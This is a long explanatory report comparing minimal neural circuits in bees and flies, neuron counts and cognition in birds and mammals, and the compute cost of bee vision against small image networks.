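In a November 2026 commentary in *Science*, the biologists Lars Chittka and Stanley Heinze asked about the minimal neural requirements for intelligence. Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026) reports that they define intelligence as adapting to new situations through cognition, rather than through instinct or trial and error. By that definition, the ball experiment is stronger evidence of intelligence than string-pulling, because most bees learned to pull strings only through training.

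According to Chittka and Heinze, a bumblebee has about 50 times as many Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's own neurons, as a fruit fly, but its whole brain has only about six times as many neurons as the fly's brain and nerve cord combined. They suggest that the larger mushroom body may have allowed new circuits to evolve that work like the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain that stores memories. Such circuits could recall a whole memory from part of it, an ability called pattern completion. A bee that has found the ball might use a circuit like this to remember where the flower is.

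Bumblebees also have more wiring than flies in the circuits for navigation, which may help them plan routes between several food sources. Their neuromodulatory system, which uses chemicals to change how other circuits respond, is more elaborate too. Chittka and Heinze think this lets a bee react differently to similar situations.

All of this evidence comes from comparing anatomy, and nobody has shown that bees use any of these circuits to move the ball to the right pit. Loukola told NPR that it may one day be possible to image a bee's brain while she solves the problem. Loukola also told Scientific American that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability, but experiments on one species cannot establish that. Chittka and Heinze leave open whether the bee's brain gained special circuits or just improved gradually on the general insect plan. If it gained special circuits,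 a model with as many parameters as a bee has synapses could still lack the arrangement of connections that makes the bee clever.

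## How small a circuit can produce these behaviours?

A honeybee can pick the picture with fewer shapes. She has nearly a million neurons, but most of them do other things, such as control flight. To find out how many neurons the task needs, modellers try to build the smallest circuit that can do it. These circuits are often tiny, but the modellers build in by hand some things that a bee has to supply for herself.

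### Counting with four neurons

Bees inspect pictures from so close that they see only a centimetre or two at a time, and they pass over the shapes one by one, as MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues found in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (2020). Vasas and Chittka showed that this habit could let a very small circuit count, in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (2018). Their circuit receives a stream of brightness levels, as if a spotlight were moving across the picture.

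The first neuron responds whenever the view gets lighter or darker, which happens at the edge of a shape. It sends its signal to two memory neurons, each of which feeds its activity back into itself so that the activity fades gradually. One memory neuron gets a strong signal and jumps close to its maximum at every change. The other gets a weak signal and climbs a little each time, so its level reflects how many edges the bee has crossed. The fourth neuron subtracts this level from that of the other memory neuron, so its output falls as the number of shapes rises.

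To choose two shapes and reject four, the simulated bee leaves if this output drops below about 0.8 during the scan and otherwise lands. Reversing the rule makes it choose the larger number. Vasas and Chittka took a real bee's flight path from *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) and fed the view along it into the circuit, which correctly predicted which pictures she landed on and which she left. The circuit also reproduced the experiment in which bees seemed to place zero before one, and chose the blank picture more reliably than the bees had. Nobody had recorded flight paths in that experiment, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal path that crosses each shape once.

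The circuit adds up changes between dark and light and has no concept of number, so it should count a single striped shape several times. This fits the evidence that bees in such tasks often use cues other than number. The circuit also can't pick the middle one of three numbers. If bees can learn to do that, they must count in some other way.

Vasas and Chittka set the strength of every connection by hand. They also supplied the landing rule and the signal that resets the memories, and they left out how a bee remembers which shapes she has already passed. The model's four neurons don't include the many smaller visual cells whose responses the first neuron sums. Vasas and Chittka expect that, with realistic noise, a bee would need tens of neurons rather than four.

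Counting takes a larger circuit without the scanning flight. Skorupski and colleagues describe an older model with 530 units that takes in the whole picture at once. It reliably tells two from three, but is barely better than chance at telling three from four. They point out that 500 extra neurons would be hard to notice even in a fruit fly's brain.

Training can replace the hand-set connections. Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, trained one simulated neuron to fire once for every handwritten "1" in an image. After about four passes through the training images, it counted correctly in 48 per cent of new ones. A small image-recognition network needed 200 passes to reach 41 per cent, but it exceeded 80 per cent after more than 5,000 passes, and the neuron had stopped improving by then. "One neuron" understates the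 model's size, because the neuron has 10,000 adjustable synapses, nearly as many as the network's 11,079 parameters. It also relied on a separate program, modelled on the early visual system, to convert each image into spikes.

### Recognising patterns by moving

Scanning also helps with tasks that involve more than edges. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025) simulates a bee that sweeps sideways past a picture and takes five overlapping snapshots of 75 by 75 pixels. The 5,625 light sensors pass their signals to 625 neurons, then to 250, then to 50 in the lobula, the last visual stage. Each lobula neuron gets input from five neurons in the layer before, one for each snapshot, with delays that make the five signals arrive together. This lets it respond to changes over time, such as a tilted bar moving across the view. The lobula neurons connect at random to simulated Kenyon cells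 in the mushroom body, which all feed a single output neuron. A weaker response from that neuron means that the simulated bee has a stronger preference for the pattern.

The model learns in two stages. In the first, it scans photographs of flowers and natural scenes without reward. Connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, and the lobula neurons learn to inhibit one another, so they come to respond to edges at different angles. In the second stage, reward weakens the synapses between active Kenyon cells and the output neuron, and punishment can strengthen them.

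After 100 training views of each pattern, the simulated bees told a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96 per cent of the time when they scanned only the lower half or the lower left corner. They scored 60 to 63 per cent when they scanned the whole pattern and 60 per cent when they stayed still, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The modellers chose which region to scan based on observations of real bees, so the model shows how much a good scan helps but not how a bee learns where to look.

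The same model learned to recognise a human face and, like real honeybees, failed when the faces were upside down. It also failed on patterns with differently tilted bars in each quarter, which real bees can learn. It still did better than chance on faces with only 36 lobula neurons, but not with 16. Those 36 neurons are only the narrowest part of the circuit. The full version has up to 156,250 connections from the layer of 625 neurons to the layer of 250, and training sets their strengths.

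When the modellers left the connections in the visual layers random, the simulated bees could no longer tell the plus from the multiplication sign. But the connections into the mushroom body were random in every simulated bee, and this did not stop the bees learning.

### Learning digits from a few examples

A mushroom body with random inputs can also learn tasks that insects don't face. Delahunt and Kutz (2018), in *Putting a bug in ML*, took a model of the hawk moth's sense of smell and replaced the smells with handwritten digits. They shrank each image, kept the 85 most informative pixels and fed each pixel to its own input unit. The input units inhibit one another and connect at random to 2,550 mushroom-body neurons, which feed ten output neurons, one for each digit.

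During training, Delahunt and Kutz told the model which output neuron was the right one. If neuron a in the mushroom body and output neuron b fire at rates fₐ and f_b, the connection between them grows by

Δw = γ × fₐ × f_b

where γ is the learning rate. If either neuron is silent, the connection shrinks. This works best when only 5 to 20 per cent of the mushroom-body neurons respond to an image, because training on a 7 then leaves most of the connections needed for a 4 alone. When too many neurons respond, training strengthens almost everything and each output neuron reacts to every digit.

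After training on one to ten examples of each digit, the moth network typically classified 70 to 80 per cent of new images correctly, up from about 15 per cent before training. It beat several standard methods with fewer than ten examples. Its accuracy levelled off at around 75 per cent on average, however, and the other methods overtook it somewhere between 30 and 100 examples.

These scores depend on a generous way of reading the outputs. Delahunt and Kutz compared each output neuron's response with its typical response to every digit, measured on 15 labelled images per digit. That adds 150 labelled images to a task meant to involve only a few. When they took the strongest output as the answer, the score after one example of each digit fell from 72 to 47 per cent. Under this stricter reading, the moth network beat an ordinary neural network with one example per digit and roughly equalled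 it with more. The moth network is still a capable learner for its size, since nearly all the learning happened in at most 25,500 connections between the mushroom body and the outputs.

### A larva's brain on photographs and chess

A modeller can copy a circuit from an animal instead of designing one. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connectome of a fruit fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses and kept it fixed. They trained only the layer that turned an image into input for 430 sensory neurons and the layer that read the answer from 218 output neurons.

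The larval network recognised 98 per cent of handwritten digits and 58 per cent of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. Yu and colleagues compared it with an artificial network that had the same number of trained parameters and a fixed random layer in the middle. The artificial network scored 97 and 52 per cent, so the larva's wiring was one percentage point better than random connections on digits.

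The six-point gap on photographs is harder to interpret. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the trained input layer alone has 3,072 × 430, or about 1.3 million, parameters, twenty times the number of connections in the larva's brain. The comparison network also lacked the larva's loops and probably had far fewer neurons. Either difference could explain the gap even if the exact wiring didn't matter. The score on photographs kept rising when Yu and colleagues enlarged the connectome up to fivefold with artificial neurons, wired at random to match its broad statistics.

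For chess, the trained part in front of the larva's wiring was more elaborate. It represented the board as a network of squares, with links for possible moves and labels showing which were legal and which captured a piece. After training on 10,000 games, the system solved 59 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, far more than transformers trained on as few games. A larger version with about 2 million parameters reached 91.7 per cent, ahead of a transformer with 9 million, but only with a conventional search six moves deep, which would improve almost any chess program. Yu and colleagues report no chess result with random wiring in place of the larva's, so it is impossible to tell how much the larva's wiring contributed.

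### Fly brains in Doom and Minecraft

The same problem affects the "fly brains" that appeared in video games in September 2026. *Cell* had just published the connectome of the adult male fly. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that within days, developers were using the connectome to play *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and *Beat Saber*. Others put it into *Minecraft*.

In Alex Wormuth's *Doom* project, each frame of the game stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons get a signal meant to drive learning (Gizmodo, 2026). In Jessica Paquette's version of *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

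A fly has no neurons for game controls such as firing a shotgun, so the developer has to decide which neural activity counts as which button. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the available code and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had been trained too heavily on one song, failed on others and made little use of what was on the screen. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections, and in those cases Mineault considers the fly wiring irrelevant.

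*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) supports the same conclusion. Brunton and colleagues connected the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and a trained network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked realistically even though the worm's wiring was not trained, and they argue that a random network would have done equally well. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, an early version appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a simulated body.

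### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) tested what the adult male fly's wiring contributes by shuffling it and repeating the experiment. They kept the input and output layers fixed and trained the strengths of all 25.6 million connections. To make the shuffled networks, they repeatedly swapped the partners of two connections, so that each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but almost none of its original partners.

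One task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. In the other, the network received a sequence of signals through the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on one leg and then weak movement on another. It had to match each sequence to a sentence that gave the events in the right order, and guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time.

| Task | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring, average |
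|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Order of events, four placements of inputs and outputs | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Order of events, one placement, 20 shuffled networks | 71.4% | 46.6% (best: 58.9%) |

This is fairly good evidence that something in the fly's wiring helps, but it may not be specific to flies. About 30 per cent of the real connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with half a per cent after shuffling. The paths from the leg sensors to the output neurons are also longer in the real fly. A random network with as many two-way connections might do just as well, and Cho and colleagues suggest testing this kind of control next.

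Other controls have given mixed results. Cho and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Pircher and colleagues in which random networks did about as well as biological ones. In Dhiman's 2026 study of the fly's visual system, most of the real wiring's apparent advantage disappeared when the real and shuffled networks started training from the same values. McAllister and colleagues found that small pieces of the fly connectome performed much like random networks but coped better with the loss of neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), mentions a study of hashing (compressing data for quick lookup) in which real fly wiring had no consistent advantage. Overall, the controls suggest that fly wiring can make some tasks easier to learn, but shuffled networks often learn them too.

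### One task is not a whole animal

Even for a single task, the size of the smallest circuit depends on what one counts. The number of neurons is a poor guide to how many parameters training had to set.

| Model | Size as usually described | Numbers set by training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting circuit, Vasas and Chittka | 4 neurons | none |
| Counting neuron, Rapp and colleagues | 1 neuron | 10,000 |
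| Moth network, Delahunt and Kutz | 2,550 mushroom-body neurons | up to 25,500 |
| Bee vision, *A neuromorphic model of active vision* | 50 lobula neurons | up to 156,250 in the visual layers |
| Larva on photographs, Yu and colleagues | about 3,000 neurons | 1.3 million, all outside the connectome |
| Adult fly on addition, Cho and colleagues | 166,700 neurons | 25.6 million |

The last row also shows that a network can be much larger than its task requires. The addition task has only 5,151 sums, so a table of answers would take up far less space than 25.6 million connection strengths.

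A million neurons would be enough for nearly 1,900 separate circuits of 530 units each, but a bee would also need to choose which circuit to use, point its eyes at the right part of the picture and turn the circuit's answer into flight. In the models, the modeller does most of this. Controlling a body can also take many neurons. Brunton and colleagues point out that a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind.

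An animal also needs circuitry for learning. Vasas and Chittka's circuit switches from choosing the smaller number to choosing the larger only when they reverse its landing rule. A bee can learn either task from sugar rewards, and can learn about smells and landmarks too. But adding up the smallest circuit for each task could overestimate what a whole animal needs, because tasks can share circuitry. The same visual layers can process both flowers and faces, and the same mushroom body can store associations with many of each.

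Counting to four therefore gives the existence-proof argument little evidence about networks of a million neurons, since far smaller ones can do it. But a bee shows that about a million neurons are enough for a single animal to count, find her way home, learn new flowers and fly.

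## Do birds and mammals with more neurons have greater cognitive abilities?

Bees show what an animal can do with a million neurons. To find out whether cognitive ability rises with neuron count, biologists can compare crows, parrots, monkeys and apes, which have between hundreds of millions and tens of billions. They need a test that very different animals can take, and finding one has been harder than counting the neurons.

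### Reaching around a transparent cylinder

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two such tests to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes both. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to resist grabbing directly at the food it can now see. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another and has to search there. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Brain volume relative to body mass had no significant effect across the whole sample.

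Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and 23 were primates. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials per bird. The table compares their results with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct first reaches |
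|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127 | 77% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 77% |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, although their brains are 94 times smaller, so brain volume does not work as a common scale for birds and mammals. Among birds alone, it still seemed to predict success. Kabadayi and colleagues fitted statistical models to data from ten bird species, their own three and MacLean's seven, and found that absolute volume was a better predictor than relative volume. If the model used natural logarithms, each doubling of brain volume multiplied a bird's odds of a correct reach by about 1.6.

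Experience may explain part of this. The three crow species, which had the highest scores of the ten species, had encountered transparent surfaces before the test. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, possibly because they were still learning that they could not reach through the tube.

Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, suggested that neuron counts might explain the crows' success, since birds pack more neurons into the same volume. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel reported that cylinder scores across birds and primates tend to rise with the number of neurons in the pallium. But parrots, which have plenty of pallial neurons, did much worse than crows, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) does not settle the question in its title. Scores also depend on the size of the cylinder, which makes them a poor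 measure of the brain. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that cats, which have only about 250 million cortical neurons, a fifth of a raven's pallial count, matched apes and crows when the cylinder was large but did significantly worse when it was small.

The A-not-B task has different problems. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on it. Among other mammals, the score had no detectable relation to brain size. They conclude that this kind of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes, but one trial per animal and four species of birds are weak evidence for so broad a claim. They also found that five tasks used as tests of inhibition fell into two groups when the same seven primate species took them.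 This is a bigger problem for the whole approach, because it means the tasks probably don't measure a single ability.

### New feeding habits in wild birds

A chimpanzee and a raven that both score 100 per cent on the cylinder task may still differ in ability. Counting the new habits a species invents avoids this problem because the count has no upper limit. In 2022 Daniel Sol, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues compared neuron counts for birds with a database of over 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. They had neuron counts for 111 species, but left out owls, which are hard to observe at night, leaving 99.

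Birds with more neurons innovated more, even after accounting for body mass, shared ancestry and how much research had been published on each species. The number of neurons in the pallium and, to a lesser extent, the cerebellum predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition. Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because it is mostly small brains that have densely packed neurons.

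According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013), innovation in birds correlates with relative brain size but not with absolute size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large bodies and poor cognitive skills. Sol and colleagues' work helps to settle the older disagreement over which measure matters, because they found that extra pallial neurons make a brain larger both in absolute terms and relative to the body. Together, the two measures accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the number of pallial neurons, but only 42 per cent of the variation in the number of brainstem neurons.

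| Study | Sample | Measure of ability | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLean and colleagues | 36 species, mostly primates | Cylinder and A-not-B tasks | Absolute brain volume |
| Kabadayi and colleagues | 10 bird species | Cylinder task | Absolute brain volume, among birds only |
| Sol and colleagues | 99 bird species | Reports of new feeding habits | Number of pallial neurons |

The relation is weak enough to disappear in a simpler analysis. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) found a correlation of −0.046 between brain size and innovation rate in 144 species, meaning brain size accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the variation. That study used brain size rather than neuron counts, so it doesn't directly contradict Sol's result.

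Reports from the wild also reflect what a bird needs to do, not just what it can do. In *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025), birds from the ancient group that includes emus and ostriches solved an unfamiliar feeding problem. A wild emu with easy access to food may never need to solve one, so ornithologists would have no such behaviour to report.

### Planning, tools and inference

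Even so, crows and parrots can do much of what apes can. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) describes them as cognitively equal to chimpanzees, with examples that include planning, tool use and statistical inference.

In the 2017 planning experiment, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a tool, then took the box away. Later they offered each bird a tray that held the tool and some useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes after that. The ravens took the tool about 80 per cent of the time, and did at least as well when the box came back 17 hours later. They also passed up a small piece of food to take the tool. Bonobos and orangutans had saved tools overnight in a similar experiment in 2006.

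But the ravens had already learned that the tool led to food, so they may have chosen it simply because they associated it with food. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner that could only form associations, and it made much the same choices as the ravens. If the ravens were also relying only on associations, we can learn little from the experiment about how many neurons planning takes.

Alex Taylor and colleagues (2007) gave seven New Caledonian crows a stick too short to reach some meat, and put a longer stick behind bars. Six of the seven first tried to use the short stick to fetch the long one, and four got the meat on their first trial. Gorillas and orangutans can also use tools in sequence. Two years later, Joanna Wimpenny and colleagues saw crows use three tools in a row, but concluded that the crows need not have planned this, since each step could have prompted the next. Güntürkün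 and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by citing a 2019 experiment in which crows had to keep track of tools and an apparatus that were out of sight.

In the inference experiment, Amalia Bastos and Taylor (2020) trained six kea to exchange black tokens for food, while orange tokens earned nothing. An experimenter drew one token from each of two jars, hiding one in each fist, and the bird chose a hand. As a group, the kea chose the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars contained the same number of black tokens or the same number of orange ones. A bird that preferred to see more black and less orange could pass both of these checks without any sense of proportion. That explanation fits less well with a later test, in which a barrier across the jar put some of the tokens out of the experimenter's reach and the kea took this into account.

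In a broader comparison in 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a battery of tests designed for primates. The ravens performed about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans, except on spatial tasks.

These experiments used between five and eight birds each, often hand-raised and used to being tested. They are decent evidence that about a billion pallial neurons are enough for these tasks. They don't show what a chimpanzee gains from its other six billion, because nobody has a test on which birds and chimpanzees could both keep improving until one reached its limit.

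Pigeons have far fewer pallial neurons than crows but can still master surprisingly complex tasks. However, Güntürkün and colleagues report that pigeons need more trials to learn an association and more examples to learn an abstract rule, and that they transfer what they have learned less well. This suggests that having more neurons improves sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given performance) more clearly than it expands the range of tasks an animal can learn.

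### The same number of neurons in two designs

Birds and mammals diverged over 300 million years ago, and their forebrains look quite different. If one design were much better, a species with that design should seem cleverer than a species with the other design and the same number of neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tested this by comparing the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons) with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and the owl monkey (1.5 billion) with the grey parrot (1.6 billion).

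The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, and wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. People recruited online then rated how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed on a ten-point scale. The final survey used 77 of these raters, after excluding those who misunderstood the task. A separate panel of six, including the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, rated a longer version of the survey.

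| Category | Larger-brained pair | Smaller-brained pair | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | No clear difference | Neither had any reports | Larger-brained animals ahead by about 3.6 points |
| Navigation and shelter | Monkey ahead by 1.0 | Monkey ahead by 1.0 | None |
| Social life | Macaw ahead by 0.8 (borderline) | Parrot ahead by 0.9 | Slight, not significant |
| Care of young | No clear difference | Not compared | None |

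Raters also thought tool use was the most informative category, so the larger-brained animals came out ahead overall, but neither birds nor monkeys came out ahead as a group. AI Impacts interprets this as weak evidence that bird and monkey brain designs give similar ability per neuron.

This evidence is very weak. The whole effect of size depends on a lack of reports of tool use by two animals that few people have studied in the wild, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity. The survey also left out anything that involved training, which excluded Alex, the grey parrot that learned to name objects and colours. It matched each bird with a monkey by total neurons, but birds have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. If pallial neurons are the ones that matter, each bird should have been rated above its monkey. The raters saw no such advantage, though a method this noisy could easily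 have missed one.

### Four features that evolved twice

A raven has about a sixth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee. If the two are equal in cognitive ability, something besides neuron count must matter. Güntürkün and colleagues propose four features that clever birds and mammals share.

Crows have a large number of associative neurons, the pallial neurons that lie between the sensory and motor areas. They have twice as many as ostriches, whose brains are 2.5 times as large. The number in a crow is also about the same as the number of neurons in a chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain most involved in planning and control. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison favours the crow, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

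The second feature is an area that works like the prefrontal cortex. In birds this is the nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back of the forebrain, where neurons respond to abstract rules and to categories such as "long" and "short". The third is a dense supply of dopamine fibres, which carries signals to these areas about which actions were rewarded. The last is that working memory in monkeys and crows involves short bursts of activity instead of constant activity, with faster rhythms for taking in new information and slower ones for controlling it.

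The prefrontal cortex and its bird counterpart grow from different parts of the embryonic brain, so Güntürkün and colleagues argue that they evolved separately, which would suggest that such an area is hard to do without. The six-layered structure of the mammalian cortex seems less important. Birds have something like it for processing the senses, but their prefrontal area consists of unlayered clusters of neurons.

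Güntürkün and colleagues call the list speculative. They also illustrate all four features in the brain of a pigeon, and pigeons learn more slowly than crows despite having a prefrontal-like area with plenty of dopamine. The shared design may be necessary for complex cognition, but it can't explain why crows outdo pigeons. The number of associative neurons is still the best candidate on the list for explaining that difference. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) rejects the idea behind such accounts, criticising biologists for treating the pallium as an onboard computer that varies mainly in capacity, as if thinking were separate from sensing and moving.

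### Elephants and whales

Elephants have far more neurons in total than humans, so total neuron count fails as a measure of cognitive ability unless elephants' abilities have been greatly underestimated. Counting only cortical neurons removes this problem, because it excludes the elephant's vast number of cerebellar neurons. Lefebvre made a similar point to the University of Barcelona but emphasised relative size, saying that humans have more pallial neurons, which makes the human brain larger relative to the body. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that relative brain size ranks capuchins and gorillas in the wrong order.

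Whales are harder to explain. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the 16 billion in a human's. If that is right, either pilot whales have abilities that nobody has found a way to test, or cortical neurons contribute less to cognition in whales than in primates.

The pilot whale estimate may be wrong, though nobody has yet done a recount. It came from counting cells in slices and scaling up, and the same method had given 12.8 billion neurons for a minke whale. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) puts the minke's count at roughly 3 billion, only about a third of the 8 to 9 billion in a gorilla or an orangutan. From that count, it places large whales between monkeys and great apes in expected ability, and it says there is no solid behavioural evidence to rank them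 with apes. This ranking would fit the correlation between neuron count and cognitive ability, but it can't count as support because it was derived from the neuron count.

### Is neuron number a sound measure at all?

Barron and Mourmourakis (2024), in *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, think that exceptions like these are typical. They accept that correlations exist but point out that the correlations weaken as researchers include more kinds of animals. If neuron number were a general measure of cognitive power, including more kinds of animals should make the pattern clearer. In their view, cognition depends on how neurons form networks, so biologists should compare models of those networks instead of neuron counts.

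Plenty of evidence casts doubt on a link between brain size and cognitive ability. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* (2025) describes a review by Lind and colleagues of tests in which mammals, birds and bees saw a sample, waited, and then had to pick the one that matched. Monkeys and apes remembered no better than the other animals. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013) reports that body size predicted ability better than brain size did in one set of primate scores, though it calls those scores neither accurate nor comprehensive.

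A recent dispute about dinosaurs raised the same issue. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and suggested that it might have had comparable abilities. Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed this, and Jensen and colleagues defended neuron counts as the best available brain-based measure. The response, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), accepts that neurons matter but argues that the correlation is too noisy to predict how a particular species behaved. Both sides could be right, since neuron counts may be the best available measure and still predict a species' behaviour poorly.

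A correlation between neuron count and cognitive ability that weakens across groups doesn't prove that neurons are unimportant. Engine power predicts speed fairly well among cars and among boats, but less well when the two are combined. Birds and primates may likewise each gain from extra neurons while starting from different levels of ability. But an artificial network differs more from any animal than a crow does from a chimpanzee, so forecasters who compare networks with animals are making the kind of comparison for which the correlation is weakest.

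The best way to find out whether neurons themselves help is to change their number and keep the rest of the brain the same. Breeders have come close to this with guppies. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) counted neurons in female guppies from lines bred for large or small brains, which differed by more than 15 per cent in brain mass relative to body size. The large-brained fish had more neurons. Earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the lines, including that large-brained females were better at learning to tell numbers of objects apart. Selection may have changed other things about the fish, but unlike crows and chimpanzees, they belong to the same species and share a basic brain plan.

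## How do trained models and animals compare on the same task?

A bee and an image network have almost nothing in common except a task, so comparing them depends on how well their two tasks match. The most detailed comparison is the check of Cotra's claim about bees and vision models. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, is named in the text as the author, but it was posted online under the username guicost, and another forum user credited it to Guilhermo Costa.

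### Matching pictures in a maze

Shor took the bees' score from *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees* (2004), in which Shaowu Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees in a three-chamber maze. A bee flew in and saw a sample picture on the wall ahead. She flew through a hole in that wall and looked through a transparent screen at four more pictures in the last chamber. Each picture had a tube beside it, but only the matching picture's tube led to sugar water. The first tube she landed on counted as her answer.

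The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. In training, one of the four was identical to the sample. In the hardest test all four were new, and the bee had to choose the one of the same kind as the sample. Bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues rule out any single simple feature as the cue and suggest that bees use several features and the way they are arranged. The bees got sugar for correct answers during the test, so they may have learned a little as they went. To limit this, the researchers kept each session to about two visits per bee.

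Shor chose a network that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It receives one labelled example from each of five categories that it did not see in training, then assigns a new photograph to one of those categories. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The photographs measured 32 by 32 pixels. Shor estimated that a bee looking through the screen saw each picture at about 20 by 20 pixels.

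The bees chose among four options and the network among five, which is harder. Shor's correction for this lowers the bees' score from 60 per cent to 55. A simpler correction, which assumes that a bee either recognises the right picture or guesses, gives 57. The network scored higher than either figure, and it was the weakest on the list Shor consulted, where scores ran up to about 90 per cent. But its categories, which ranged from aeroplanes to cats, were probably easier to tell apart than two kinds of flower.

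The bees' 60 per cent score may not measure sorting, because they scored about the same when one of the four pictures was identical to the sample, which needs no sorting. Shor attributes both scores to the bees' coarse view of the pictures, and that seems the most likely explanation.

### Is the network a thousand times cheaper?

Shor estimated the bee's brain at 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with Carlsmith's formula, counted a third of that as relevant to the task, and assumed that a choice takes five seconds. That gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice. The estimate for the network was 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousand times less. The table changes one step of Shor's calculation at a time and keeps the rest the same.

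| Step | Shor's value | Alternative | Bee's cost divided by network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 5 s | 1 to 30 s | 200 to 6,000 |
| Share of the brain | a third | all of it | about 3,000 |
| Bee's FLOP/s | middle of the range | ends of the range | about 17 to 92,000 |
| Network's FLOP per picture | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 20 |
| Pictures the network processes | 1 | 5 | 200 |

The five-second figure is a guess. Roughly ten bees each made about two visits in a ten-minute session, which allows 30 seconds per visit. Shor reduced this to five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily" because a visit involves more than choosing.

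The third of the brain represents the mushroom bodies, which Shor assumed do most of the bee's visual processing and learning. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, instead place vision in the optic lobes and describe the mushroom bodies as memory centres. The network's layers also do the work of the optic lobes, so a fair count would include both regions. Including both can raise the estimate of the bee's compute at most threefold, because the count already covers a third of the brain.

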